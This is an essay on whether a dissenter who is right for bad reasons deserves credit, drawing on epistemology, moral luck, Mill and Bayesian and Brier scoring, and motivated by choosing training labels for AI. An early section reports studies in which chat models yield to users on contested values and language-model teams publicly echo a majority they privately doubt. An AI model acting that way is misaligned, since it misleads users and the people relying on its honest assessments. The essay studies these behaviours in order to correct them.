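# Scoring Dissent by Outcome or by Process When the Dissenter Was Right for the Wrong Reasons

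## The problem of the dissenter who is right for bad reasons

Dissent is stated disagreement with a group's prevailing view while the matter is still open. A dissenter is vindicated when later events or new evidence show that their conclusion was right. People tend to credit vindicated dissenters with good judgement, even though a right conclusion can follow from a bad argument or from no argument. Whether a dissenter who was right for bad reasons should earn credit is an old puzzle about luck and merit. It is now also a practical problem for people who train AI systems, because they must choose which examples of past disagreement a model should learn from.

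In an invented case, an engineer named Ruth sits on the panel that clears a rocket for launch. Everyone else votes to go, but Ruth votes no. She says the launch will fail because it is the thirteenth in its series and falls on a Friday. Two minutes after liftoff, a valve in the upper stage sticks and the rocket breaks up. Nobody on the panel, including Ruth, had mentioned the valve.

Colin sits on the panel for a different launch. He has read the vibration tests on a new batch of fuel-pump bearings, in which 31 of 40 cracked, and has checked that the flight will shake the pump about as hard as the tests did. He says the launch will fail. The others point to the pump's good record with older bearings and overrule him, and the rocket flies perfectly. Weeks later a technician discovers that a badly fitted clamp on the test rig had cracked the bearings, which nobody at the meeting could have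 known.

Ruth's objection is a lucky dissent, because her conclusion proved right although her reasoning was unsound. Colin's is a sound but unvindicated dissent. There are three obvious ways to label them. An outcome label depends only on whether the conclusion proved right. A process label depends only on the quality of the reasoning, given what people knew at the time. A combined label requires both a right conclusion and sound reasoning.

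| Reasoning | Conclusion | Outcome label | Process label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Sound | Wrong (Colin) | None | Credit | None |
| Unsound | Right (Ruth) | Credit | None | None |
| Unsound | Wrong | None | None | None |

The labels differ only for Ruth and Colin. Under the combined label, Colin gets no credit because of a clamp he had no way of knowing about. The combined label also doesn't guarantee that the good reasoning had anything to do with the right answer. If a sticking valve had destroyed Colin's rocket too, he would have reasoned well and been right that the launch would fail, so he would receive the combined label even though the bearings were fine.

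These cases are also simpler than most real dissent because the dissenters make flat predictions. If Colin had put the chance of failure at one in five, a single successful launch would hardly have shown that he was wrong.

### Resulting

Poker players call judging a decision by its outcome "resulting", a term the poker player Annie Duke popularized in her book *Thinking in Bets* (2018). In an interview with Nautilus, *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), she describes it as drawing "too tight a relationship" between the quality of an outcome and that of the decision behind it. A chess player who loses can be fairly sure of having made a bad move somewhere and can look for it, but a poker player can play a hand perfectly and still lose.

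Duke's example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl. The Seattle Seahawks were four points down, one yard from the goal line, with 26 seconds left. Their coach, Pete Carroll, called for a pass, the other side intercepted it, and the next day's headlines called it the worst play in the game's history. Duke asks what the headlines would have been if a Seahawk had caught the ball. She also thinks the call was a very good one, though she saves that argument for her book. Even without it, the example shows that the newspapers judged the call by whether the pass was caught.

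*Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), an Amstat News column by the statistician Mark Otto, applies the same four cases to decisions in general and names them in card players' terms. A good decision is a deserved win if it ends well and a bad beat if it ends badly. A bad decision that ends badly gets its just deserts. Ruth's cell, a bad decision that ends well, is "dumb luck". Otto thinks this case does the most damage, because the decider is rewarded before anyone notices that the process was flawed, and then does the same thing again.

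Duke and Otto recommend much the same remedy, the simplest form of outcome-blind review, in which you describe the situation to someone else without revealing how it ended. Psychologists call the underlying habit outcome bias and study it through experiments. Applying the lesson from poker to dissent is an imperfect inference, because a professional plays thousands of hands, enough for luck to average out, while few people dissent from a whole panel more than a handful of times.

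### Why anyone would label dissent

The interest in labelling comes from a worry that AI systems may learn to make disagreement disappear. Developers commonly train chat assistants by having people compare answers and favouring the kind they prefer. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this teaches an assistant to agree and to minimise friction. When the assistant's earlier position annoys a user, the answer that wins the comparison is the one that ends the annoyance, usually by giving way. Their test was small, with 198 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 on GPT-4o. On questions of contested values, both models shifted towards the user's view, and these shifts scored low on whether they were based on reasons.

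A group of models can lose disagreement in a similar way. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave teams of language models problems they could solve only by pooling clues held by different members. They told some teams to answer honestly, told others to value cohesion, and gave the rest no special instruction. The more the instructions encouraged conformity, the more often a model that privately favoured another answer stated the majority's answer in public. Here "privately" means only that the researchers asked the model the same question in a separate query and told it that nobody would see the reply.

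Mansuri and colleagues also offer a simple model of when withheld disagreement stops a team from correcting its mistakes. Let *c* be the share of disagreements that members withhold, *a* the rate at which members who conform in public come to hold the majority's answer in private too, and *γ* the net rate at which seeing dissent moves members to the right answer. A small correct minority can grow only while *c* stays below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With their illustrative values (*γ* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5), the threshold is about 0.55, so a team that withholds more than 55% of its disagreements cannot recover from a nearly unanimous mistake. In the experiments, the benefit of discussion shrank as teams moved above their thresholds, and it nearly vanished when the researchers forced every member to conform. Forcing full candour helped only one of the four models they tried, since the other three already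 said in public what they answered in private. The researchers used prompts to make members conform or speak candidly, and the exchanges followed a rigid format with no free argument. Applying the results to a model *trained* for harmony is therefore an inference, though a natural one.

Dissent can also disappear quickly. In the debates between models that *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examines, every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. A verification vote corrected errors when held before the debate, but corrected none when held after it. Some disagreement is lost before training starts. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) point out that when several people label the same example, developers often keep the majority's label and discard the rest, even when the minority knows the subject best.

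Rewarding all dissent would be a poor remedy. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 benchmark questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%) and wrong on the other 511. Correct dissent was common enough to be worth recovering, but it has to be distinguished from the rest. One proposal is to review old disagreements and reward the dissent that later events vindicated.

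Training a model on labels means showing it many labeled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until it tends to produce the kind of output that was labeled good. In training with rewards, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the model is adjusted to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. This can also strengthen anything that regularly accompanies a high score, whether or not the designer meant to reward it.

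*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses something close to an outcome label on dissent. It adds a made-up consensus to exam questions ("90% of people choose X") that is right exactly half the time. A model that answers correctly against a false consensus gets a bonus on top of the ordinary reward for accuracy, and one that follows the false consensus is penalized. A model is also penalized for rejecting a true consensus, but it gets no bonus for agreeing with one. A program checks that the answer contains some reasoning in the proper format, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is any good, so Ruth would get the bonus.

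Scoring by outcome needs a penalty for wrong dissent. Suppose vindicated dissent earned one point, failed dissent lost *k* points and silence earned nothing. A dissenter with probability *p* of being right would expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* points, so objecting would beat silence whenever *p* exceeded *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, the best strategy would be to object to everything. Setting *k* to one would make objecting worthwhile only when the dissenter was more likely right than wrong.

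Dissent can be tested by more than whether it proved correct. He et al. train a small classifier to decide when to overturn the vote, using an outcome label that records whether the minority's answer matched the answer key. But the classifier's inputs include scores for each side's reasoning from a model that does not know the right answer, and these amount to a process label. Vishwarupe et al. ask whether a change of position rested on a reason or on pressure. They could hardly use an outcome label, since contested values have no answer key. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) uses neither test and looks for posts that stir controversy without attracting abuse, a standard that a politely expressed but unfounded belief might meet.

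Nobody appears to have compared the labels directly by training three copies of one model on the same archive of past dissent, with a different label for each copy. Until somebody does, any claim about what a model would learn from each label has to rely on related evidence.

### What makes a reason wrong

A dissenter can be "right for the wrong reasons" in several ways. The argument may rest on a false premise. Suppose an engineer says that the launch will fail because the supplier changed the alloy in the valve and the new alloy sticks in the cold. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the supplier never changed the alloy. The inference may also be invalid, with true premises that do not support the conclusion, as when an engineer argues that a failure is due because the last nine launches went well. Or the dissenter may be guessing, with no argument, and say no on a whim or because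 someone ought to.

Ruth and Colin both reasoned from a false premise. Ruth's was a superstition, and her conclusion would follow if thirteenth launches on Fridays really did fail. Colin believed that the tests had exposed weak bearings, when they had exposed a bad clamp. But Colin had good evidence for his belief, and Ruth had none for hers. A process label therefore has to reflect what the dissenter had good grounds to believe on the day, not whether the premises turned out to be true. A grader who marks Colin down for the clamp is letting the outcome influence the label.

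Some automated graders already score these faults separately. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds where the written reasoning of several models diverges and has another model judge the branches there. The judge's rubric has separate headings for factual accuracy, logical soundness, and whether the assumptions are explicit and well supported. Ruth would fail on assumptions and could pass on logic. But Yang and colleagues train the judge on pairs in which the preferred branch is the one that led to the true answer. Because this training signal comes from the outcome, a branch that reached the right answer through a mistake could end up as the preferred example.

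Some cases are harder because a bad argument doesn't always mean a bad process. A technician who has listened to fuel pumps for thirty years might dislike the sound of this one but, when pressed for a reason, say something silly about the weather. Her argument is as bad as Ruth's, but she is responding to a real signal that she cannot put into words. She would get no credit under a process label based on the minutes of the meeting. An outcome label would credit her if the pump failed, but it would credit Ruth just as readily. Someone who is guessing can also claim a trained ear, and the minutes of one meeting would not distinguish the guesser from the technician, but a long record of earlier calls might.

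### What the credit is for

People disagree about Ruth largely because they use "credit" for different purposes. One is desert, or giving people the praise and blame they have earned. Duke's advice in the Nautilus interview, not to be too hard on yourself when things go badly or too proud when they go well, suggests crediting Colin and not Ruth. That verdict is not obvious, because philosophers have disputed how far luck can affect what a person deserves.

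Another purpose of scoring dissent is to decide whom to trust next time. Outcomes count for more when judging reliability, provided there are enough of them. Duke remarks that one car accident tells her little about a driver, whereas fifteen in a year tell her plenty. One failed launch similarly tells the panel little about a dissenter. Ruth's method gives the panel no reason to consult her about the fourteenth rocket, but the technician could be worth consulting even if nobody ever works out what she hears.

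Credit can also shape the future behaviour of the dissenter and of everyone watching. Otto's complaint about dumb luck applies here, because if Ruth is rewarded she will go on consulting the calendar. But a reward that depends only on outcomes can still encourage a sensible way of deciding. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to report honestly what they believe, describes a football referee who trusts his linesmen. After the match an infallible video review checks all his decisions, and he earns a reward for each one he got right. His best policy is to say what seems most likely on every call, which here means following the linesmen, and he is honest even when a call turns out wrong.

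The example assumes a reliable check on every call. An archive of past dissent is unlikely to offer that, since people remember the lone objector who predicted a disaster correctly better than the many who predicted disasters that never happened. The referee also has no special reason to dissent, whereas a panel may want to encourage dissent. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on how organisations that give dissent no formal route can come to treat warning signs as acceptable noise. A chair who worries about this could thank Ruth for speaking up without praising her argument, and still decline to rely on her at the next launch. A single training label would have to combine all of these responses into one mark.

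## Whether a lucky dissenter deserves credit: the philosophical arguments

This section asks whether Ruth deserves anything for having been right, not whether the panel should consult her about the next launch or whether thanking her would encourage other people to speak up. Philosophers have seldom asked this question about dissenters, but they have argued at length about whether someone who reaches the truth by luck knows it, and about whether people deserve praise or blame for results they did not control. Applying either debate to dissent takes some inference.

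### Right by accident

Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief, meaning that you know something if it is true, you believe it, and you have good grounds for believing it. Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, attacked this definition with short counterexamples. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge. Gettier explains that the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, whereas Smith based it on the coins he counted in Jones's.

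With small changes, this becomes a case of dissent. Suppose everyone in the office expects the company to hire an outsider. Smith alone says the job will go to someone on the staff, because the president has told him that Jones will get it. Smith gets it instead. He had good evidence and was right, so he would receive the combined label, although his evidence was about the wrong man. Colin would have been in the same position if a stuck valve had destroyed his rocket while the bearings held.

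Smith reasoned well and was still lucky, but Ruth did not reason well, so she is more like Charlie, a character in John Greco's *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2004). Charlie longs to see his fiancée, and only for that reason believes he will make his connection in Chicago. He does make it. He also has excellent reasons to expect this, but he doesn't recognise them and they play no part in his belief. Similarly, a panel member could have the damning test report in his bag but vote no for an unrelated reason. A grader who asked only whether good evidence was available would pass him. A process label therefore has to depend on the reasons that moved the dissenter, which the minutes may not record.

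### Credit for ability

Gettier's cases left philosophers looking for what Smith's belief lacks. Ernest Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, answers that it lacks aptness, and that knowledge is apt belief. He treats a belief as a performance with an aim, like an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits the target *because* it is skilful. Likewise, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if it is true because the believer formed it competently.

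Sosa describes a perfectly aimed arrow that one gust of wind blows off course and a second blows back into the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate because it hits and adroit because the archer shows skill, but it is not apt, because the skill does not explain the hit. Smith's belief is like that shot. Ruth's is like another of Sosa's examples, an ace that a poor tennis player hits once by a fluke, which is accurate but neither adroit nor apt. Colin's was adroit but inaccurate.

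The combined label requires only that a dissent be accurate and adroit, so the arrow with the two gusts would qualify. Crediting only apt dissent would also require checking whether the rocket failed in the way the dissenter's reasons gave grounds to expect. That may take an accident investigation, and it can't be done from an archive that records only "launch failed."

Sosa also separates the shot from the decision to take it. An archer in a competition has to shoot when his turn comes, but a hunter can hold his fire, so we can judge the hunter's choice of shot as well as his aim. Sosa calls a shot "meta-apt" when the choice to take it shows competence in assessing the risk. A well-chosen shot may still miss. A hunter who has been drinking may foolishly shoot in a storm and, if the wind happens to drop, still hit the target through real skill.

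Dissent is closer to hunting than to competition, since nobody on the panel had to object. Colin took a sensible risk given the evidence he had, and he can be given credit for that even though he was wrong. Silence can be judged the same way. Sosa counts deliberately holding back as a performance of its own, aimed at avoiding failure, and he accepts that it can be cowardly. A panel member who had read the bearing tests and kept quiet out of timidity would have avoided being wrong about that launch, but would deserve little praise for it.

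Greco reaches a similar view of knowledge by starting from blame. He borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that blaming someone for an event is partly a way of explaining it, and he extends this to praise. A person deserves credit of some kind for an action only if the action has value of that kind, it is the person's own, and the person's relevant character or ability is an important part of why it happened. The baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. deserves credit when he runs for the wall, leaps and catches the ball. In a second version, Griffey trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head into his glove. The catch counts and it is Griffey's, but his ability doesn't explain it. On this account, knowledge requires a true belief that the believer holds because of reliable intellectual abilities. Ruth's objection was true and it was her own, but she doesn't deserve credit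 for being right because her ability doesn't explain why she was.

The technician with the trained ear does better on Greco's account, which doesn't require people to know how they arrive at their beliefs. He thinks they rarely do. He requires that they use a reliable disposition when they are trying to get at the truth. Credit therefore depends on what produced the belief, and a person's stated argument is only evidence of that. If the technician's ear is reliable, she can deserve credit for believing that the pump will fail, even though her argument about the weather is worthless.

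On this view, a lucky person can still deserve credit. Greco suggests that a person loses no credit for coming by the evidence in an odd way, but does lose it if the way they get from that evidence to the truth is odd. If a draught had blown the bearing report onto Colin's desk, and the bearings had then failed as he predicted, he would deserve as much credit as if he had requested the report.

The phrase "an important part" is the weak spot. What counts as important depends on what is normal in the situation and what the people asking care about, and Greco admits his account of this is incomplete. His example is Bucky Dent's home run, which knocked the Boston Red Sox out of the play-offs. Boston fans put it down to luck, since Dent rarely hit home runs and the ball would have been an easy out in any other park. Yankees fans point out that he was strong enough to hit it that far. A vindicated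 dissenter can expect a similar dispute, with friends stressing judgement and the people who voted the other way stressing luck.

### Knowledge without much credit

Jennifer Lackey thinks it is a mistake to tie knowledge to credit. In *Knowledge and credit* (2008), she describes Morris, who gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to reach the Sears Tower. The passer-by, a lifelong resident, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but he is right because she knows the city. He did little more than avoid asking someone obviously unreliable.

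Lackey turns this into a dilemma. If the standard for credit is strict enough to exclude people like Smith, it also excludes Morris, so people can know things without deserving credit for them. If the standard is loose enough to include Morris, it includes Smith too. *Risk Sensitive Credit* (2019) acknowledges that her criticism "has been hard to overcome" and proposes another version of the credit theory in response.

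Wayne Riggs, whom Lackey quotes, denies that Morris knows anything, because taking a random stranger's word is terrible practice. Lackey answers that by this standard you would not know the name of the woman next to you on a plane even after she told you. Greco replies that Morris has an ability to tell good informants from bad ones. Lackey grants that Morris could spot a drunk but says a plausible liar would have fooled him. Sosa offers Morris partial credit, as a quarterback shares the credit for a touchdown pass with his team.

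Lackey uses the case of Isabella to argue that partial credit cannot be what turns a true belief into knowledge. Isabella spends three days on a long proof. One night her roommate, as a joke, removes a negation sign from one step, and the next night the roommate adds one to another step. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella, suspecting nothing, reaches a true conclusion. Lackey argues that Isabella deserves *some* credit, since most of the work was hers and it was good, but that she still doesn't know the conclusion.

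For dissent, the objection matters most when the dissenter is passing on someone else's discovery. Suppose a panel member's brother works at the valve factory and tells her that the valves stick. She votes no because of this, and the valve sticks. She knew the launch would fail, but the credit for finding that out belongs mostly to him, though she may deserve separate credit for speaking up. Riggs (2009), in *Two problems of easy credit*, allows for such cases by distinguishing credit as praiseworthiness from credit as attributability. A true belief could then be attributable to someone who has done nothing to earn praise for it.

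None of this supports giving Ruth credit. Lackey denies Morris credit because Morris's abilities don't explain his success, and Greco applies a similar test. They disagree about whether knowledge always brings credit, but Ruth had no knowledge. Isabella's case does count against all-or-nothing labels. A dissenter may do days of careful analysis, make a mistake, and still be right because a second mistake offsets the first. Calling that dissent simply sound or unsound would misdescribe it.

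### Luck and control

The other debate concerns moral praise and blame. Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) shows how often ordinary judgement ignores a principle that sounds obvious, that people should be assessed only for what is within their control. A driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked, and who gets home without incident, is guilty of minor carelessness. But if a child runs into the road and is killed because he cannot stop in time, he and everyone else will judge him far more severely, although he was no more careless. Philosophers call luck in how one's actions turn out "resultant" luck.

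The control principle counts heavily against outcome credit. Suppose a second Ruth is on the panel for another thirteenth launch that falls on a Friday. She votes no for the same reason, but the launch succeeds. The two cases differ only in the valve, which neither woman controlled. If the principle is right, they deserve the same credit, but an outcome label gives it only to the first. Colin's clamp was beyond his control too, so it shouldn't count against him.

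But the principle applies to more than results. Colin didn't control whether he was on the distribution list for the test report, or whether he was born with a good head for numbers. Nagel also discusses luck in circumstances and character, and he finds that if we discount everything a person didn't control, hardly anything remains to assess. Greco concludes that a general ban on luck "shrinks the sphere of moral responsibility to nothing", and that an adequate theory must allow some kinds of luck. Someone who favours outcome credit can then ask why Ruth may not benefit from the luck of the valve if Colin may benefit from the luck of having seen the report.

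Greco would answer, as he argued earlier, that a person can deserve credit for finding something out even if luck put them in a position to do so. Ruth's luck came later, and it made her right without her having found anything out.

Other philosophers accept that results change what a person deserves. Nagel gives them an example in the leaders of the American Revolution, who were dissenters. If the revolt had ended in slaughter and harsher rule, he writes, it would still have been a noble attempt, but its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped bring on their compatriots. On this view, the result is part of what they did. Margaret Urban Walker, in *Moral Luck and the Virtues of Impure Agency* (1991), defends holding people to account for more than they control, partly because nobody could depend on a person who disowned every consequence that luck affected.

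This is a serious reply, but it works better for revolutionaries and drivers, who caused the results we judge them for, than for forecasters. Ruth didn't make the valve stick, and she didn't save the rocket either, because the panel overruled her. Her prediction was simply correct. Accepting resultant luck gives us a reason to hold dissenters responsible for what their dissent causes, such as a needless delay or an averted disaster, but much less reason to credit them for being right when they were outvoted.

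### Mill on opinions without grounds

Defenders of dissent often quote John Stuart Mill, who might seem to be on Ruth's side. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues against silencing any opinion. The opinion may be true, and people who suppress it assume that they cannot be wrong. If it is mostly false, it may still contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually stop understanding what it means. Mill even says that we should thank anyone who contests an accepted opinion.

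According to the argument from prejudice, dissent is worth hearing even if the dissenter is wrong. Once Colin objected, the others had to say why they trusted the pump, whether or not the bearings were sound. Experiments can test whether groups really do think better after hearing a mistaken dissenter.

But Mill is severe about true opinions held without grounds. He says that someone who believes the truth without knowing the reasons for it, and could not answer an ordinary objection, does not hold it as a rational being should and does not know it. Truth held in this way is just "one superstition the more", and in Ruth's case the word superstition applies literally. Mill is criticizing conformists who take a correct belief on authority, and he does not discuss a lone objector with a correct hunch. Still, his complaint is about the missing grounds, so it applies whether or not the opinion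 is popular.

Mill also thinks that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. Colin had heard the panel's argument from the pump's record and had a reason to think that the new bearings made it irrelevant. Ruth couldn't have answered if anybody had asked how many thirteenth launches had gone well. Mill even says that truth gains more from the errors of a person who thinks independently, "with due study and preparation", than from the true opinions of people who don't let themselves think. This comes close to ranking Colin above Ruth, but she doesn't exactly fit Mill's second group, because she did think for herself to some extent, though without any study.

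So Mill would have the panel listen to Ruth, and he would not have it admire her for being right.

### The dissenter and the claim

Those two verdicts are compatible because one is about the dissenter and the other is about the contribution. Sosa and Greco ask what part a person's ability played in a success, the control principle concerns what the person had any control over, and Mill's remarks on grounds concern how a person ought to hold an opinion. These all bear on the dissenter. Mill's case for letting people speak is mostly about what an opinion does for those who hear it, so it bears on the contribution. The argument from resultant luck bears on both, since it counts the effects of a contribution as part of the case for praising or blaming the person who made it.

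Sosa gives an example of how much the quality of a shot can differ from its value. A man defending himself aims at his attacker's head, misses, but hits the shoulder and stops the attack. The shot was bad, but it was far more valuable than a perfect shot at a circle drawn in the sand.

If Ruth's vote had made the others uneasy enough to order one more inspection, and the inspectors had found the valve, her objection would have saved the rocket. The panel could reasonably have recorded it as the most useful thing anyone said that day without thinking any better of her judgement. If Colin's objection had led somebody to take the test rig apart, they would have found the loose clamp weeks earlier, and the panel would have had reason to be grateful for a false claim. Ruth's actual objection was true but changed nothing, so the panel has little reason to be grateful for it.

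## What being proved right shows about a dissenter's judgement

Even if Ruth deserves no praise for being right, the panel still has to decide whether to listen to her next time. That depends on how much a correct call shows about her judgement. You can calculate this exactly with probability theory if you know how often good and bad dissenters turn out to be right. Nobody has good figures for real dissent, so most of the numbers below are invented. The real data come from economic forecasters, and applying them to a dissenter on a panel is an inference.

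### A thousand dissents

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 dissents, 200 of them carefully reasoned and 800 carelessly reasoned. 40% of the careful dissents proved right, compared with 10% of the careless ones. Even most of the careful dissents were wrong, which is plausible because a consensus usually has some basis.

Of the 200 careful dissents, 40% (80) proved right, as did 10% (also 80) of the 800 careless ones. Labelling dissents by outcome would therefore credit 160 dissents, half of them careless, and give no credit to the 120 careful dissents that proved wrong, like Colin's.

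A process label needs somebody to judge the reasoning, and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer passes 80% of the careful dissents and 20% of the careless ones, and her mistakes are unrelated to the outcomes. She passes 160 of each kind. The combined label keeps only the dissents that passed review and proved right, which are 64 of the 80 careful dissents that proved right and 16 of the 80 careless ones.

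The table compares the labels by precision (the share of credited dissents that were careful) and recall (the share of careful dissents that received credit).

| Label | Careful dissents credited | Careless dissents credited | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 80 | 80 | 50% | 40% |
| Process | 160 | 160 | 50% | 80% |
| Combined | 64 | 16 | 80% | 32% |

The outcome and process labels are equally precise because a careful dissent is four times as likely as a careless one to prove right and four times as likely to pass review. But the process label covers twice as many careful dissents. The combined label is the most precise, but it leaves out 136 careful dissents, including 96 that passed review and were excluded only because they proved wrong.

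A different reviewer could change the ranking. If a reviewer passed 60% of the careful dissents and 40% of the careless ones, the process label's precision would fall to 27%, well below the outcome label's. The combined label also depends on the reviewer ignoring the result, which evaluators find hard to do. If knowing that a dissent had come true led the reviewer to pass half of the careless ones, 40 would get through instead of 16, and the combined label's precision would fall from 80% to 62%.

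### Repeated vindication

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds of careful after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if careful ÷ chance of the evidence if careless)

In the archive, the odds that a dissent is careful start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. A vindication multiplies those odds by 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1), which makes them even, so the dissenter is 50% likely to be careful. If the same person dissents again and is right, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. A third vindication raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. This assumes that each person is consistently careful or consistently careless.

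The multiplier is the ratio of the two success rates, so the gap between them can mislead. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) gives an example with equal numbers of good and bad performers, in which the good ones succeed half the time and the bad ones 5% of the time. Someone who succeeds is 91% likely to be good. If the rates were 95% and 50%, the gap would be the same, but someone who succeeded would be only 66% likely to be good.

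This helps the technician with the trained ear, because three correct calls out of three would be good evidence that she hears something real. Ruth's one vindication helps her much less. The panel has heard her argument and knows how bad it is, so she starts below the one-in-five chance of an unknown dissenter.

A dissent that proves wrong multiplies the odds that the dissenter is careful by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds, so it takes between three and four misses to cancel one hit. A dissenter with one hit and nine misses has about a 2.5% chance of being careful. The 94% figure therefore applies only to someone who dissented three times and was right every time. A careless dissenter who objects thirty times can also expect three hits, and the two would look the same in an archive that recorded only hits.

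Multiplying the ratios also requires the cases to be independent. For a dissenter of a given kind, being right once must not change the chance of being right again. Suppose an engineer objects to three launches because they all use the same valve, and it sticks every time. She has made one discovery, or one lucky guess, but it appears in the archive as three successes. If the three results were bound to come out the same way, the second and third add no evidence, and she is still only 50% likely to be careful. A similar problem arises in judging an economist who predicts a recession, a fall in house prices and a rise in unemployment in the same year.

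Success can also make later success easier. In one version of Denrell and colleagues' model, good performers succeed 60% of the time at first and bad ones 40%. An early success brings money and contacts, which raise the rates to 70% and 59.5%. After one success, a person is 60% likely to be good. A second success raises that only to 63.8%, because the first one helped bad performers more than good ones. If the rates had stayed the same, two successes would have given 69%. A vindicated dissenter may likewise gain access to better data and private briefings, so her later correct calls owe less to her judgement.

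In the same model, a mixed record can be better evidence of ability than a perfect one. Suppose that after an early failure good performers succeed half the time and bad ones only 5% of the time. Someone who fails and then succeeds is 87% likely to be good, which is higher than for the person with two successes. Denrell and colleagues find a similar pattern among Canadian players in the National Hockey League, where those the junior league had initially passed over scored more points and earned more than those it had picked. If colleagues stop inviting a dissenter to meetings after one wrong call and the dissenter is right the next time anyway, that dissenter might deserve similar respect.

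### Scoring the misses

An outcome label can only mark a dissent right or wrong. If the dissenter and the consensus both state probabilities, a scoring rule can measure how much better or worse the dissenter did. The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it compares the stated probabilities of "yes" and "no" with the outcome, counting the answer that proved correct as 1 and the other as 0, and adds the squares of the two differences. A lower score is better.

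Suppose the consensus puts the chance of a launch failing at 10% and the dissenter puts it at 60%. If the launch fails, the consensus scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 and the dissenter scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the dissenter is ahead by 1.30. If it succeeds, the consensus scores 0.02 and the dissenter 0.72, so the dissenter is behind by 0.70.

If the true chance of failure is *p*, the dissenter's average gain over the consensus is

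1.30*p* − 0.70(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 0.70

which is positive only when *p* is above 35%. That threshold is halfway between the two forecasts. The statistician David Aldous explains why in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021). On average, the squared error of a forecast *q* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the same for everybody, so the forecast closer to the true chance does better.

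Suppose the consensus said 10% and the dissenter said 60% in every case in the archive. The careful dissents were right 40% of the time and gained 0.10 points on average. The careless ones were right 10% of the time and lost 0.50 on average. In total, the 200 careful dissents finish 20 points ahead of the consensus and the 800 careless ones finish 400 points behind, although each group received 80 credits under the outcome label.

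Unlike a label that counts only hits, the Brier score penalizes both reckless dissent and overstatement. A careful dissenter who believed the chance was 40%, and said so, would gain 0.18 on average instead of 0.10. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

Luck can still decide the score in a single case, so dissenters need to be scored over many. If Ruth had put the chance of failure at 60% because it was a Friday, she would have beaten the consensus by 1.30 when the valve stuck, and Colin would have lost 0.70 for saying the same about his launch. Over ten dissents of this kind, being right four times is enough to finish ahead of the consensus. A careful dissenter manages that about 62% of the time and a careless one about 1% of the time. Finishing ahead is therefore strong evidence of care, but more than a third of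 careful dissenters would finish behind, so finishing behind proves little.

Few dissenters have a record that long, and minutes seldom include a probability. Anyone labelling an old archive would have to guess how confident each dissenter had been, probably after finding out who was right.

### When a bold success signals poor judgement

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that being proved right can count against a forecaster, whereas in the archive it at least counted in the dissenter's favour. Their formal model of extreme events, such as a runaway hit, implies that correctly predicting one may indicate poor ability. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who takes all the evidence into account seldom predicts one. NYU Stern, Fang's business school, says in its summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, that irrational forecasters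 who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions. Because they make more extreme predictions, they also make more of the correct ones.

An invented market shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 new products, 50 become big hits. Early customers rave about 40 of the hits, but also about 190 of the 950 flops. Anna knows how rare hits are. Even when customers rave, the chance of a hit is only 40 in 230, or about 17%, so she always predicts a flop and is right 950 times. Ben predicts a hit whenever customers rave, and he is right about 40 hits and 760 flops, or 800 products. Ben makes all the correct predictions of hits even though he is the worse forecaster overall.

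Anyone who looked back only at the 50 hits would give Ben 80% and Anna zero. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that evaluating forecasts only on extreme events is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when the evidence is noisy. An archive compiled from famous disasters would have the same fault, because it would leave out every occasion when people predicted no disaster and none happened.

But Anna's record isn't better for every purpose, because counting correct answers treats a missed hit and a false alarm as equally bad. An investor who could make a fortune from one hit might prefer Ben's list of 230 products to Anna's empty one, and a launch panel would want to hear about a 17% chance of an explosion. Anna would be more useful if she stated the 17% and let the panel decide what to do.

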